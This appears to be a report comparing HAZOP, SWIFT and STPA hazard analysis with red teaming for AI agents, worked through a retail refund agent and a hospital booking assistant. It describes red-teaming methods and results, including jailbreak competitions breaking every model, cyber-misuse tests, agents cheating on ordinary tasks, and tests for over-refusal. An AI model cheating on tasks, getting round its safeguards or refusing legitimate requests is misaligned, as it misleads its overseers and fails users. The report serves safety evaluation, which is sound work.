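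| Handover, LATE timing: a case from Friday evening waits until Monday | Nobody staffs the queue at weekends | An urgent case waits more than two days | Staff take the oldest case first | Question: who answers at weekends? (head of customer service) |

The worksheet has no column for risk ratings. Bridges and Massello advise against using a risk matrix in the meeting. They estimate that teams without one spend 25% less time and find 10–20% more scenarios.

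In the row about last year's policy, the model correctly applies the page it receives, and it would pass any test in which the testers supplied the right page. The outdated page, the old delivery record and the weekend queue all lie outside the model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists failures that customer-service tasks like those in τ-bench naturally bring out: incorrect information, policy violations, unfinished transactions and misunderstood customers. A team working from that list would probably think of the improper promise and the cancelled order, but it would have less reason to ask about the courier's schedule or the weekend rota.

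The row about the promise shows why a team should question the safeguards it lists. Chambers warns that an AI system and its AI safeguard can fail together if they learned from similar data. A second model that screens replies could therefore approve a generous promise for the same reason the first model wrote it. If software inserts the refund amounts from the payment records, the figures no longer depend on either model, although the agent could still make a promise in words.

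Three of the rows end in tests that a red team could start from. For the cancelled order, the tester has to check the whole outcome and could follow τ-bench's approach. According to *Counsel* (2026), τ-bench compares the database at the end of a conversation with the state it should be in, and also checks that the agent gave the customer any required confirmation. The retail part has 115 such tasks. This comparison would reveal a stray cancellation, but it might miss a refund issued before the order check, because the final database could look the same. To catch that, the tester needs a log of the agent's actions in order.

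The agent's handling of a distressed customer is harder to test. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people, kept the agent and scoring the same, and found that the people behaved differently. For example, a real customer might mention a burn in passing and then give up, rather than announce that they are upset as a simulated one might. The worksheet therefore assigns this test to the head of customer service, whose staff have read many such messages.

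A timer would help with the weekend queue. For processes that run in steps, ASEMS Online calls for the HAZOP team to have details of every "watchdog", such as an alarm that sounds if an action is not complete within 30 minutes. The retailer could set one on each handover. But the timer would start only when the agent hands a case over, so it would not help customers whose cases the agent never hands over.

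Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *StoreBench* (2026), people running a simulated online shop left 7% of returns unhandled. They scored 0.944 for reliability of service, while no model scored above 0.852. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they could retry once and the researchers compared one selected human result with each model's average over three attempts. The retailer's team should examine what staff do with a case as carefully as it examines the agent.

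### Two hazards the grid is poor at raising

If the returns policy lets the agent waive the photograph of a damaged item in sympathetic cases, a customer might discover that "the seal was broken and I have a baby at home" always works, and post the sentence online. If a thousand people use it to claim $40 each, the retailer loses $40,000. Every conversation looks normal at every node because the message is complete, the refund is below the limit, and the agent grants only what it is allowed to. The deviation is in the number of similar claims, which the grid does not include as an attribute.

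Primatech holds that the standard guidewords can generate any conceivable deviation if the team applies them to the right attribute. That is true here, since applying MORE to "claims with the same wording" identifies the hazard exactly. But a team that follows one message from node to node has little reason to think of that attribute. A global node, "all refunds in a week", would make the attribute much easier to spot. A fraud specialist would also help, and IEC expects designers to identify foreseeable misuse as part of the requirements.

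The safeguard would be an alert when many claims use the same wording. Repeating the study every year wouldn't be enough, because the sentence could spread in an afternoon. Chambers argues more generally that reassessment at fixed intervals, or after set triggers, can miss risks that change over time.

The grid also handles simultaneous changes poorly. On March 1 the retailer cuts the return period from 30 days to 14, with an exception at the foot of the page for goods bought earlier. In the same week the supplier updates the model. The policy staff have tested the new page with the old model, which applied the exception correctly, and the software staff have tested the new model with the old page, which had no exception. Once both changes are live, the new model overlooks the exception, and the agent refuses refunds to customers who are entitled to them.

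Using the guide word PART OF, the team might well write "the agent applies only part of the policy", but it probably wouldn't list this pair of changes as the cause, because each change passed its own test. ASEMS Online notes that HAZOP concentrates on single failures. The retailer couldn't simply work through every pair of deviations, because 120 deviations make 7,140 pairs, which would take 595 hours at five minutes each.

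Studying the change itself as a procedure is more practical. The nodes become steps: publish the new policy, remove the old one, switch models, run the tests. The guide word BEFORE, which the team left out of the original eight, then leads directly to the hazard, because the tests ran before the last change. Chemical companies often skip the equivalent study. Bridges and Massello say that 80% of catastrophic accidents in their industry happen outside routine operation, for example during start-up or shutdown, yet many companies thoroughly analyse only normal operation. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI agents, but the retailer can expect new models and policies regularly, and requiring it to rerun the tests on the final combination would add little work.

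### The handover node as a SWIFT

In the HAZOP, the handover node has 24 combinations, which take two hours to work through. In a SWIFT, the team would consider the node as a whole, category by category. ASEMS Online suggests that the team write down as many questions as it can before answering any, and that the leader then start with those that seem to have the worst consequences. The questions might include the following five.

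| Category | Question | Consequence | Next step and owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| External influences | What if a product recall brings 500 reports of burns in one morning? | Urgent cases wait behind routine ones | Safeguard: a recall plan with extra staff (head of customer service) |
| Human error | What if an employee relies on the agent's summary and doesn't read the conversation? | The employee misses an injury that the summary leaves out | Test: give staff faulty summaries (training manager) |
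| Maintenance | What if the retailer reorganises its teams and cases go to an inbox that nobody reads? | Customers wait indefinitely | Safeguard: an alarm if nobody opens a case within 15 minutes (software lead) |
| Equipment malfunction | What if the system that stores the queue is down? | The agent tells customers that someone will call, but staff have no record of them | Question: what does the agent do when it can't store a case? (IT manager) |
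| Emergencies | What if a customer threatens to harm themselves? | Fifteen minutes is too long | Question: who takes such cases, and how fast? (head of customer service) |

Bridges and Massello estimate, from experience rather than an experiment, that a what-if analysis without guidewords takes 30–40% as long as a HAZOP of the same system. At that rate, the handover node would take 36 to 48 minutes and all five nodes would take three to four hours, although SWIFT's checklists would add some time.

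Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran an experiment with staff from a London service for patients on blood-thinning drugs. A two-hour SWIFT produced 61 risks, and a six-hour HFMEA, including lunch, produced 72. The researchers had fixed the length of both workshops in advance to fit them into one day, so SWIFT's much higher rate of risks per hour shows how much a team can list in two hours, but not how long it would take to finish.

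The refund agent's SWIFT also covers two cases that the grid handles badly. One is the recall, which affects many customers at once, like the shared sentence. The other is the threat of self-harm, which exposes a fault in the design intent itself, because an employee who responds after 14 minutes has met it and may still be too late. A HAZOP team could miss that case unless someone questioned the 15-minute limit.

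SWIFT examines the node in less detail than HAZOP. Applying PART OF to the content, a HAZOP team would consider a handover that arrives without the photographs. With AS WELL AS, it would consider a summary that includes another customer's details. Applying REVERSE to authority, the team would consider a loop in which the employee returns the case to the agent and the agent hands it over again. With AS WELL AS, it would consider an agent that keeps replying after the employee has taken over, giving the customer two different answers. A SWIFT team might think of any of these, but its categories don't lead to them. Both lists are invented, so they can't show which method would find more.

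A SWIFT can be more detailed than this. Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012), in *Beyond FMEA*, describe the technique as flexible as well as high-level. In the study by Potts and colleagues, facilitators asked questions at each step of a detailed diagram of the clinic's work. One of these, "What if the patient list was not obtained", is close to applying the guide word NO. The more steps a team examines this way, the less time SWIFT saves.

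The retailer could reasonably run a two-hour SWIFT over the whole deployment and then spend four hours on a HAZOP of the refund command and the handover, where mistakes cost money or leave an injured customer without help. That takes six hours instead of ten. The outdated policy belongs to one of the three nodes that would no longer get a HAZOP, so the SWIFT checklist should include "What if the agent works from the wrong document?"

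## The case for relying on red teaming and evaluations

Three rows of the refund agent's worksheet ended in a test because nobody in the meeting could know how the model would react to a forged approval or to a customer who mentions a burn in passing. One objection to the whole exercise is that the team has to run the model anyway, so it could skip the meetings and spend the time on testing. Large AI developers already work roughly this way.

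### Testing before launch in 2026

Microsoft has published one of the fuller accounts of an expert red team. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that the company's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They recommend starting from a harm that would matter where the product is used and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Testers sometimes play an attacker and sometimes an ordinary user, such as someone in distress who turns to a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident, although most research assumes an attacker. The team asks specialists to judge a product's advice in fields such as medicine.

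Microsoft had so many products to test that it had to automate. Its free software, PyRIT, generates variations on a test prompt, sends them to the model and scores the replies. Other researchers have automated some of the planning too. Before writing any tests, the system in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) breaks a broad category such as hate speech into components and pairs each with concrete scenarios and an expected harmful outcome.

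Developers can also use public competitions and fixed benchmarks. Gray Swan, a company that sells this kind of testing, runs both and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company has held 19 competitions since September 2024 and paid more than $1 million in prizes. It draws on competitors' attacks for its 17 benchmarks, which give every model the same tasks so that the results are comparable. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data.

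A benchmark can only measure harms that someone has already defined, whereas a red team can discover new ones. Benchmarks for the most serious risks are also still in development, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

### One exercise, from choosing harms to retesting

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which also sells red teaming, tests whether a model would help someone attack a computer system. The process begins with two documents that the team writes before anyone interacts with the model.

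The first is a list of what to test, which pairs each of eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, with each of 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The resulting list of 160 combinations resembles a HAZOP grid with an attacker's actions in place of deviations.

The second document sets the scoring rules. Graders first rate how harmful the request is, using the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous answer makes the prompt look more sinister. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. The two ratings together determine the severity. Working code for a security scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own software, and a critical one if the user named a target.

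In September 2026 the company tested six models on 1,849 human-written prompts. A language model graded the replies, counting a reply as a violation if it was both offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest violation rate was 44%, from an open-weight model. The rate was below 16% for every closed model from a leading developer, and below 1% for the best two.

The same exercise also tests for the opposite fault, refusing legitimate requests, since most people who ask about computer security are defending something. The team writes four versions of a request on one topic and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. A HAZOP team might identify both faults by applying LESS and MORE to the model's caution, but it would have no figures for either.

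After the scoring, someone has to fix the model and test it again. Microsoft calls this a break-fix cycle, and its teams went through several rounds on the Phi-3 family of models. Retesting matters because a fix can create a new problem. For example, a retailer that makes its refund agent stricter about forged approvals should rerun the tests with genuine approvals to check that the agent still accepts them.

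### How developers choose what to test

The decision to test for cyber misuse determined everything else in Scale's exercise. Leading developers explain such choices in safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies with similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, includes rules for Risk Reports and their outside review. In the first Risk Report under version 3 of the policy, Anthropic chose to cover "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The system cards that accompany each of its new models also analyse some dimensions of risk.

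Developers disclose less about how they arrive at their lists. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examined frameworks that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025. The frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. Companies have revised their frameworks since then, and a company could use HAZOP internally without announcing it.

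A more recent review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the gap persists. It describes HAZOP and SWIFT as available techniques for finding sources of risk, but says that many developers' frameworks concentrate on what a model can do, such as help to build a weapon, and what it tends to do, such as undermine safeguards. The frameworks pay less systematic attention to where a model runs, who has access to it and what it is connected to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also finds a focus on capabilities, and adds that it remains unclear which hazardous events a developer of frontier AI should identify.

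The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring a procedure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of its code of practice that deals with the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs it agrees to follow a "structured process". It compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which of them the model poses. It must always include four:

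- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company then writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Suggested sources of information include expert interviews, incident databases and community consultations, and suggested tests include red teaming. The company must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods of risk modelling, but the measures on identifying and analysing risk do not name or require HAZOP, SWIFT, STPA or any other hazard-analysis method.

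They have an appendix that lists 37 possible sources of risk, including access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and use of a model for something it does badly. A SWIFT leader would recognise this kind of aid, and a team could turn each source into a what-if question. But the company applies the list to a model as a whole and doesn't have to go through it node by node.

The code's requirements for testing are firmer. Evaluations must be reproducible and must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Signatories must check how well their safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. The code sets out 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. It also requires qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

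Very few organisations will follow these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may choose another way of complying with the underlying law, which the Commission was due to start enforcing on August 2, 2026. The experts who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to this chapter. The chapter covers those companies' models. The companies should also consider the software that others may build around a model, but the code does not cover a retailer's returns policy or weekend rota.

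### What only a test can show

A pump's manufacturer can state how much water it will deliver at a given pressure. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a language model, because it learned its behaviour from data and its developers can't predict its replies by reading the design. This is the strongest reason to rely on testing. Microsoft's red team reported two findings that a HAZOP team could have argued either way from a document alone. Developers had given the Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, but the safeguards carried over surprisingly well when the red team tested Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A workshop would reasonably have listed weaker safeguards in other languages as a likely deviation. The red team also found that larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that this ability may also make a model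 easier to turn against its own safeguards.

Testing also measures how often something goes wrong, and a HAZOP worksheet contains no such rates. A model may answer the same prompt safely nine times and harmfully the tenth, so a single trial is weak evidence. To look for gender bias in an image generator, Microsoft's testers sent each prompt 50 times and counted who appeared in the pictures. A safety team can save the failing prompts, rerun them after a fix and compare the rates.

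Gray Swan's competition of November 16–27, 2026 gives an idea of how large testing has become. The company counted each message to a model as an attempt and each success in producing forbidden behaviour as a break.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| People who took part | 4,508 |
| People who achieved at least one break | 1,179 (26%) |
| Attempts | 5.7 million |
| Breaks | 157,308 (2.8% of attempts) |
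| Lowest rate among 24 ranked models | 0.3% of attempts (GPT-6.1 Terra) |
| Highest rate among 24 ranked models | 11.4% of attempts (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

Participants broke all 24 models at least some of the time. Almost three quarters of the participants never broke a model, while the rest averaged 133 breaks each. A six-person HAZOP team from a retailer is unlikely to include anyone with that skill, and it probably could not imagine in an afternoon what thousands of people find over twelve days of competing for prize money.

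The rate per message can make a model look safer than it is. If every message had an independent 0.3% chance of success, a person who sent 1,000 would have a 95% chance of at least one break (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, because skilled attackers succeed much more often than others and learn from their failures. The figures are still useful for comparing models, but Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the demand for testing and chose which behaviours counted as breaks.

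Some of its benchmarks need no attacker. One measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A retailer choosing a model for its refund agent would want to know these rates, and it couldn't learn them through discussion.

Testing can also correct the safeguards column. Ziosi and colleagues point out that engineers in older industries know from long experience how well their safeguards work, while many safeguards for frontier AI have little or no record in real use. The refund agent's worksheet lists "a second model screens replies" as a safeguard. Until someone measures how many bad replies the second model catches, the team has no good reason to worry less about the first model.

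### Coverage, and the harms nobody chose

A high failure rate on a test is informative, but a low rate is no evidence about harms outside the test. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes covering a system's whole "harm surface" as the main aim of red teaming. It repeats the criticisms that in-house teams favour the developer's categories of harm over those users might name, and that popular lists of harms are too general for the norms and values of a particular setting. The refund agent would pass every available chemical, biological and cyber test but could still promise refunds it isn't allowed to grant.

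In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature. They argued that red teaming is valuable but loosely defined, and that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions to guide future exercises. These questions can make a team state its scope, but they don't by themselves generate a list of harms.

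Bullwinkel and colleagues partly answer this criticism. They want testers to begin with the product's setting rather than a standard list, and to test the complete system, including filters, databases and ordinary software. In one case, their team found a serious weakness in an outdated component of a video-processing application, unrelated to the AI model. But starting from a product's possible impacts requires someone to think of them, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge is often difficult, so the result depends on who takes part.

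### STAR and its instructions

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and Google tried to make red teaming more systematic in a way that closely resembles guidewords. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, thought that testers who may attack whatever they like tend to gather around familiar or easy targets. Adding testers doesn't necessarily help, because they may all find the same weakness. The researchers therefore had software write a separate set of instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with random values for up to five parameters:

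- the rule that the tester should try to make the model break, taken from a content policy
- how adversarial to be: low, medium or high
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment
- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target

The groups were four race labels, three gender labels, and eight combinations of the two, fifteen in all. With two rules and three levels of adversariality, there are 90 different assignments before the kind of use and the topic vary. A HAZOP leader who asks about "late handover" and then "no handover" also uses a fixed scheme to direct people to cases they might not have chosen to examine.

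In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with an unnamed proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns each. Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both explanations and gave another rating. The annotators included medical professionals and fact-checkers for the relevant rules, and members of the targeted groups for hate speech and stereotypes.

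STAR's testing took 1,614 hours, or a little under 12 minutes a conversation, and the annotation took another 1,622. By comparison, a ten-hour HAZOP of the refund agent with six participants takes 60 person-hours. STAR produced thousands of observations of a real model, so the two efforts have different outputs, but few companies launching a customer-service agent could devote 3,200 hours to testing and annotation.

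The instructions did steer the testers. Attacks were spread fairly evenly over the demographic groups, except for three groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people. Because the values varied independently, the researchers could also examine combinations afterwards without further testing. When they considered race and gender separately, the model was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another. But it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, which tests of race and gender one at a time would have missed.

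The evidence that STAR improves coverage is weaker. Weidinger and colleagues compared STAR conversations with those from two earlier exercises, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacking conference, and with real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used software to arrange them by similarity, then divided them into twenty themes. The table shows the share of each source's conversations that fell into six of those themes.

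| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | under 1% | under 1% | 13% |

STAR's instructions moved the testing to subjects the researchers had chosen, but did not spread it more widely than free choice would have. Its three largest themes account for 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's and 43% for DEF CON's. This is what Weidinger and colleagues mean when they claim better control with no more clustering.

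The last two rows matter more for a deployment. Together they contain 43% of the conversations that real users complained about, yet all three red-teaming exercises barely covered them. Some of the difference has innocent explanations, such as that STAR's testers couldn't upload documents and that the software may have grouped conversations partly by style. Weidinger and colleagues still conclude that red teams need to do more to cover real failures. STAR's designers had not included bad advice among the harms to test, so no combination of parameters could lead to it.

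STAR differs from HAZOP mainly in that it starts with a rule and varies the ways of breaking it, so the harm is known in advance, while a HAZOP team has to discover the harm. The two methods are still compatible. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that STAR could cover any set of failures that can be expressed as combinations, and a retailer could use the nodes, attributes and guidewords from its HAZOP as the parameters. One tester might then be told to play a polite customer whose case should go to a person and check whether it does.

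STAR limited its instructions to five parameters because more would have overloaded testers. The researchers expect that highly specialised testers may do worse when confined to a script, and suggest using the instructions as a starting point for these testers.

STAR seems to have no direct successor that applies its parameters to a deployed product. *AutoRedTeamer* similarly breaks a named risk into settings and motives, but automates the work. The closest later research examines STAR's premise that a red team's instructions shape what it finds.

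### How much the instructions matter

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than five hundred words, and the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others gave a detailed list of harms. Two exercises described as testing the same system for the same kind of harm may therefore have little in common.

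The researchers then experimented with the instructions from five real exercises. They rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the researchers tried each attack on five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced usable results. Another model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

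| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Names a broad harm / a narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without a definition of harm / with one | 18.7% / 15.1% |

More specific instructions did not reliably produce more failures. As instructions became more specific, the attack success rate fell for physical harm and loss of autonomy, while for psychological harm it fell and then rose. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. An organisation's low failure rate may therefore partly reflect the brief it gave its testers.

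The findings about examples and definitions are less certain because the researchers did not vary these features independently. Each feature came with one of the five original sets of instructions, which also differ in other ways. The attacker was software, and human attackers might respond differently. The main patterns reappeared when a leading commercial model wrote the attacks and when it was the target.

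These results give reason to expect only modest gains from turning guidewords into tests. A precise instruction such as "see whether the agent cancels the rest of the order" lets a team control what it tests, but may not expose more failures per hour than a vague one. Feffer and colleagues call coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". If they are right, teams need a method for making that decision, and a guideword study is one candidate.

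### Different testers, different results

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that what a red team finds also depends on factors such as who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it makes and whether the model can use tools. It notes that researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results.

Even the same automated tester can give different results from one run to the next. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which language models tried to break into one deliberately vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded completely in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in only 56%, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so repeated runs with it would reveal more of the system's weaknesses. These are small, older models, and stronger ones may behave more consistently, but the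 practical advice not to draw conclusions from a single run still holds.

Neither experiment had two independent human teams test the same deployment and counted the failures that both found. Such a comparison would show how much one team is likely to miss. STAR reports only a related measure, the agreement between annotators who read the same conversation, which was 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If people often disagree about whether a transcript contains a failure, two red teams would probably report different numbers of failures even if they made the same attempts.

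A test also has to be large enough to detect rare failures. Suppose the retailer runs 300 test conversations and sees no improper refunds. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no improper refunds in 300 conversations about 5% of the time. At 50,000 conversations a month, a 1% rate means 500 improper refunds. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones.

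Readers of red-teaming reports often can't tell how large or realistic a test was. Of the publications Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some include the full instructions given to testers, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and some mention red teaming without describing the instructions. The researchers suggest that a team unable to publish its instructions should at least describe them under standard headings. Microsoft's team already records each finding under five headings: the system, the person the tester imitated, the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. This makes findings easy to compare, but it doesn't show which parts of a product nobody tested, whereas the empty rows of a HAZOP worksheet would.

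### Testing the model without the deployment

Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack on a model alone may not work against the finished product, and that testers who ignore the rest of the product will miss weaknesses in it. Many practitioners seem not to follow this advice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that the practitioners it studied, who design red-teaming techniques, datasets and evaluations, often neglect the context in which people will use the model. Only three participants had developed techniques for multi-turn conversations, although they regarded these as closer to real use. Scale's 1,849 prompts were also single-turn, though the company recommends testing a model as a working agent too.

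A conscientious red team could test the retailer's whole deployment, using the live returns policy, a copy of the payment system and the staff who take handovers. It would probably find the cancelled order and the double refund. To find that nobody works at weekends, the team would have to run a test on a Saturday and wait for an answer. No one would think to do that without already suspecting a problem with the rota, and it would have been easier to ask about weekend cover in a meeting.

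## The case for systems-theoretic analysis instead

A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent, so the method works best when the design intent is sound. The refund agent's 15-minute handover limit was unsound for a customer who threatened self-harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that accidents in which every part works as intended are becoming more common, and that HAZOP's assumptions are too old to cover them. She recommends STPA, which she developed as an alternative.

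### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson thinks HAZOP and other tools from the same era assume that accidents start when a component fails, or when operating conditions deviate and make one fail. Engineers who assume this try to make parts more reliable, add backups and put barriers between one failure and the next. But software doesn't wear out or stop at random. It usually causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation they did not foresee, and Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements. Operators now mostly supervise automation, and they make mistakes because they have lost track of what it is doing. Leveson expects AI to make these problems worse in process control.

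Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warmed it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. They added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly, and nothing in front of them showed how fast the temperature was climbing. The ethylbenzene did react, and gas built up. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic device closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. Every protective device worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor exploded.

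The example supports Leveson's point about failures better than her point about HAZOP. A guideword team that applied NO to the flow of gas towards the flare could have found that the liquid protection would stop it. Neither method could have revealed that the catalyst was reactive, because its composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the original tests.

Leveson also calls HAZOP "very powerful" and grants that it examines deviations as well as failures. Her criticism is therefore weaker against HAZOP than against FMEA. It still applies in part because HAZOP looks for deviations from an intention and depends on that intention being correct.

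### The four steps, applied to one cancellation

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. The team defines the losses it wants to prevent, draws the system as a set of controllers, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out why a controller might give them. If a hospital has an AI assistant that reads patients' messages and can cancel their appointments, the assistant is a controller, and cancelling an appointment is one of the commands the team would examine.

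The team first lists losses, such as harm to a patient whose treatment comes too late. It then lists hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Two will do here:

- H1: a patient who needs care by a certain date has no appointment before it
- H2: the clinic keeps a slot for someone who won't come

"The assistant misreads a message" is a possible cause, so it does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes it easy to overlook others.

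Next, the team draws the control diagram. Each controller, whether a person or software, sends commands down and receives feedback from below. The table below shows what part of the hospital's diagram might look like.

| Controller | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic manager, over the assistant | Sets the rules for cancelling | A monthly count of cancellations |
| Assistant, over the booking system | Cancels an appointment | The list of booked times, without the urgency of each referral |
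| Assistant, over the patient's plans | Tells the patient not to come | None |

In the third step, the team puts four questions to every command. The last column below gives the nearest HAZOP guideword.

| Question | Unsafe cancellation | Hazard | Nearest guideword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be unsafe not to give the command? | The assistant doesn't cancel after a patient has said they can't come | H2 | NO |
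| Could it be unsafe to give it? | The assistant cancels the wrong patient's appointment | H1 | OTHER THAN |
| Could it be unsafe to give it? | The assistant cancels at the patient's own request, but the referral is urgent and the patient has no other appointment | H1 | None fits well |
| Could it come too early, too late or out of order? | The assistant cancels the old appointment before it has secured a new one | H1 | EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER |
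| Could it stop too soon or last too long? | Does not apply, because a cancellation has no duration | | MORE or LESS, applied to duration |

The fourth question covers only continuous commands, such as braking. It would apply here if the assistant could also hold a freed slot while waiting for a reply.

Each entry must state the context that makes the command unsafe, because nobody would build a command that was always unsafe. The team can then negate the entry to get a requirement. For example, the third row becomes the requirement that the assistant must not cancel an urgent appointment until the patient has another one or a clinician agrees.

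In the last step, the team looks for causes. Leveson and Thomas emphasize the controller's picture of the situation, which can be wrong because feedback is false, late, misread or missing. The assistant might treat an urgent scan as routine because the urgency appears only in the referral letter, which the booking system doesn't pass on. The team also considers commands that are correct but have no effect. If the booking system rejects a cancellation and sends no error message, the assistant may tell the patient not to come while the slot stays blocked.

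### What the guidewords leave out

The four questions are a short list of guidewords. The Handbook adds that a command with an adjustable amount can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction, which corresponds to MORE, LESS and REVERSE. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to the same machine in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* and got mostly similar results, which they attribute mainly to the similarity between the questions and the guidewords.

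Leveson and Thomas describe the four categories as "provably complete". This is logically plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof covers only the types of unsafe command, not the contexts in which they occur. A team that never thinks of urgent referrals will answer all four questions and still omit the third row of the table. Primatech's claim that guidewords can generate any deviation has the same limit.

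The control diagram is a bigger difference, because a HAZOP team works from whatever drawings the designers have, while an STPA team must draw who commands what and what information comes back. The word "None" in the hospital's diagram is a finding even before the team asks any questions. By contrast, the refund agent's five nodes don't cover how a manager would learn that refunds had gone wrong.

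HAZOP also starts from deviations from the intended design, whereas STPA starts from the harm to be prevented. If the assistant cancels an urgent scan at the patient's request, as its designers specified, a HAZOP team has no deviation to record. An STPA team starts with the patient being left without an appointment and asks which commands could cause that.

A HAZOP team could adopt much of this without changing methods. It could draw the control diagram before the first meeting, make each feedback path a node, and ask at every node whether the design intent could itself cause harm. Once the diagram includes the manager's count of cancellations, for example, the team can apply the guide word LATE to it and treat the result as an ordinary deviation.

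### Direct comparisons with HAZOP

Leveson admits that very few scientific comparisons of STPA and HAZOP exist. The one she considers most scientific is a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, which looked at a carbon dioxide removal unit in a fertiliser plant. A HAZOP team with decades of experience examined the design before the plant opened and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP had not identified one of the contributing problems, the need to cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit shut down. An STPA team that did not know about the fire then analysed the same design information and anticipated the fire's causes. This team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time.

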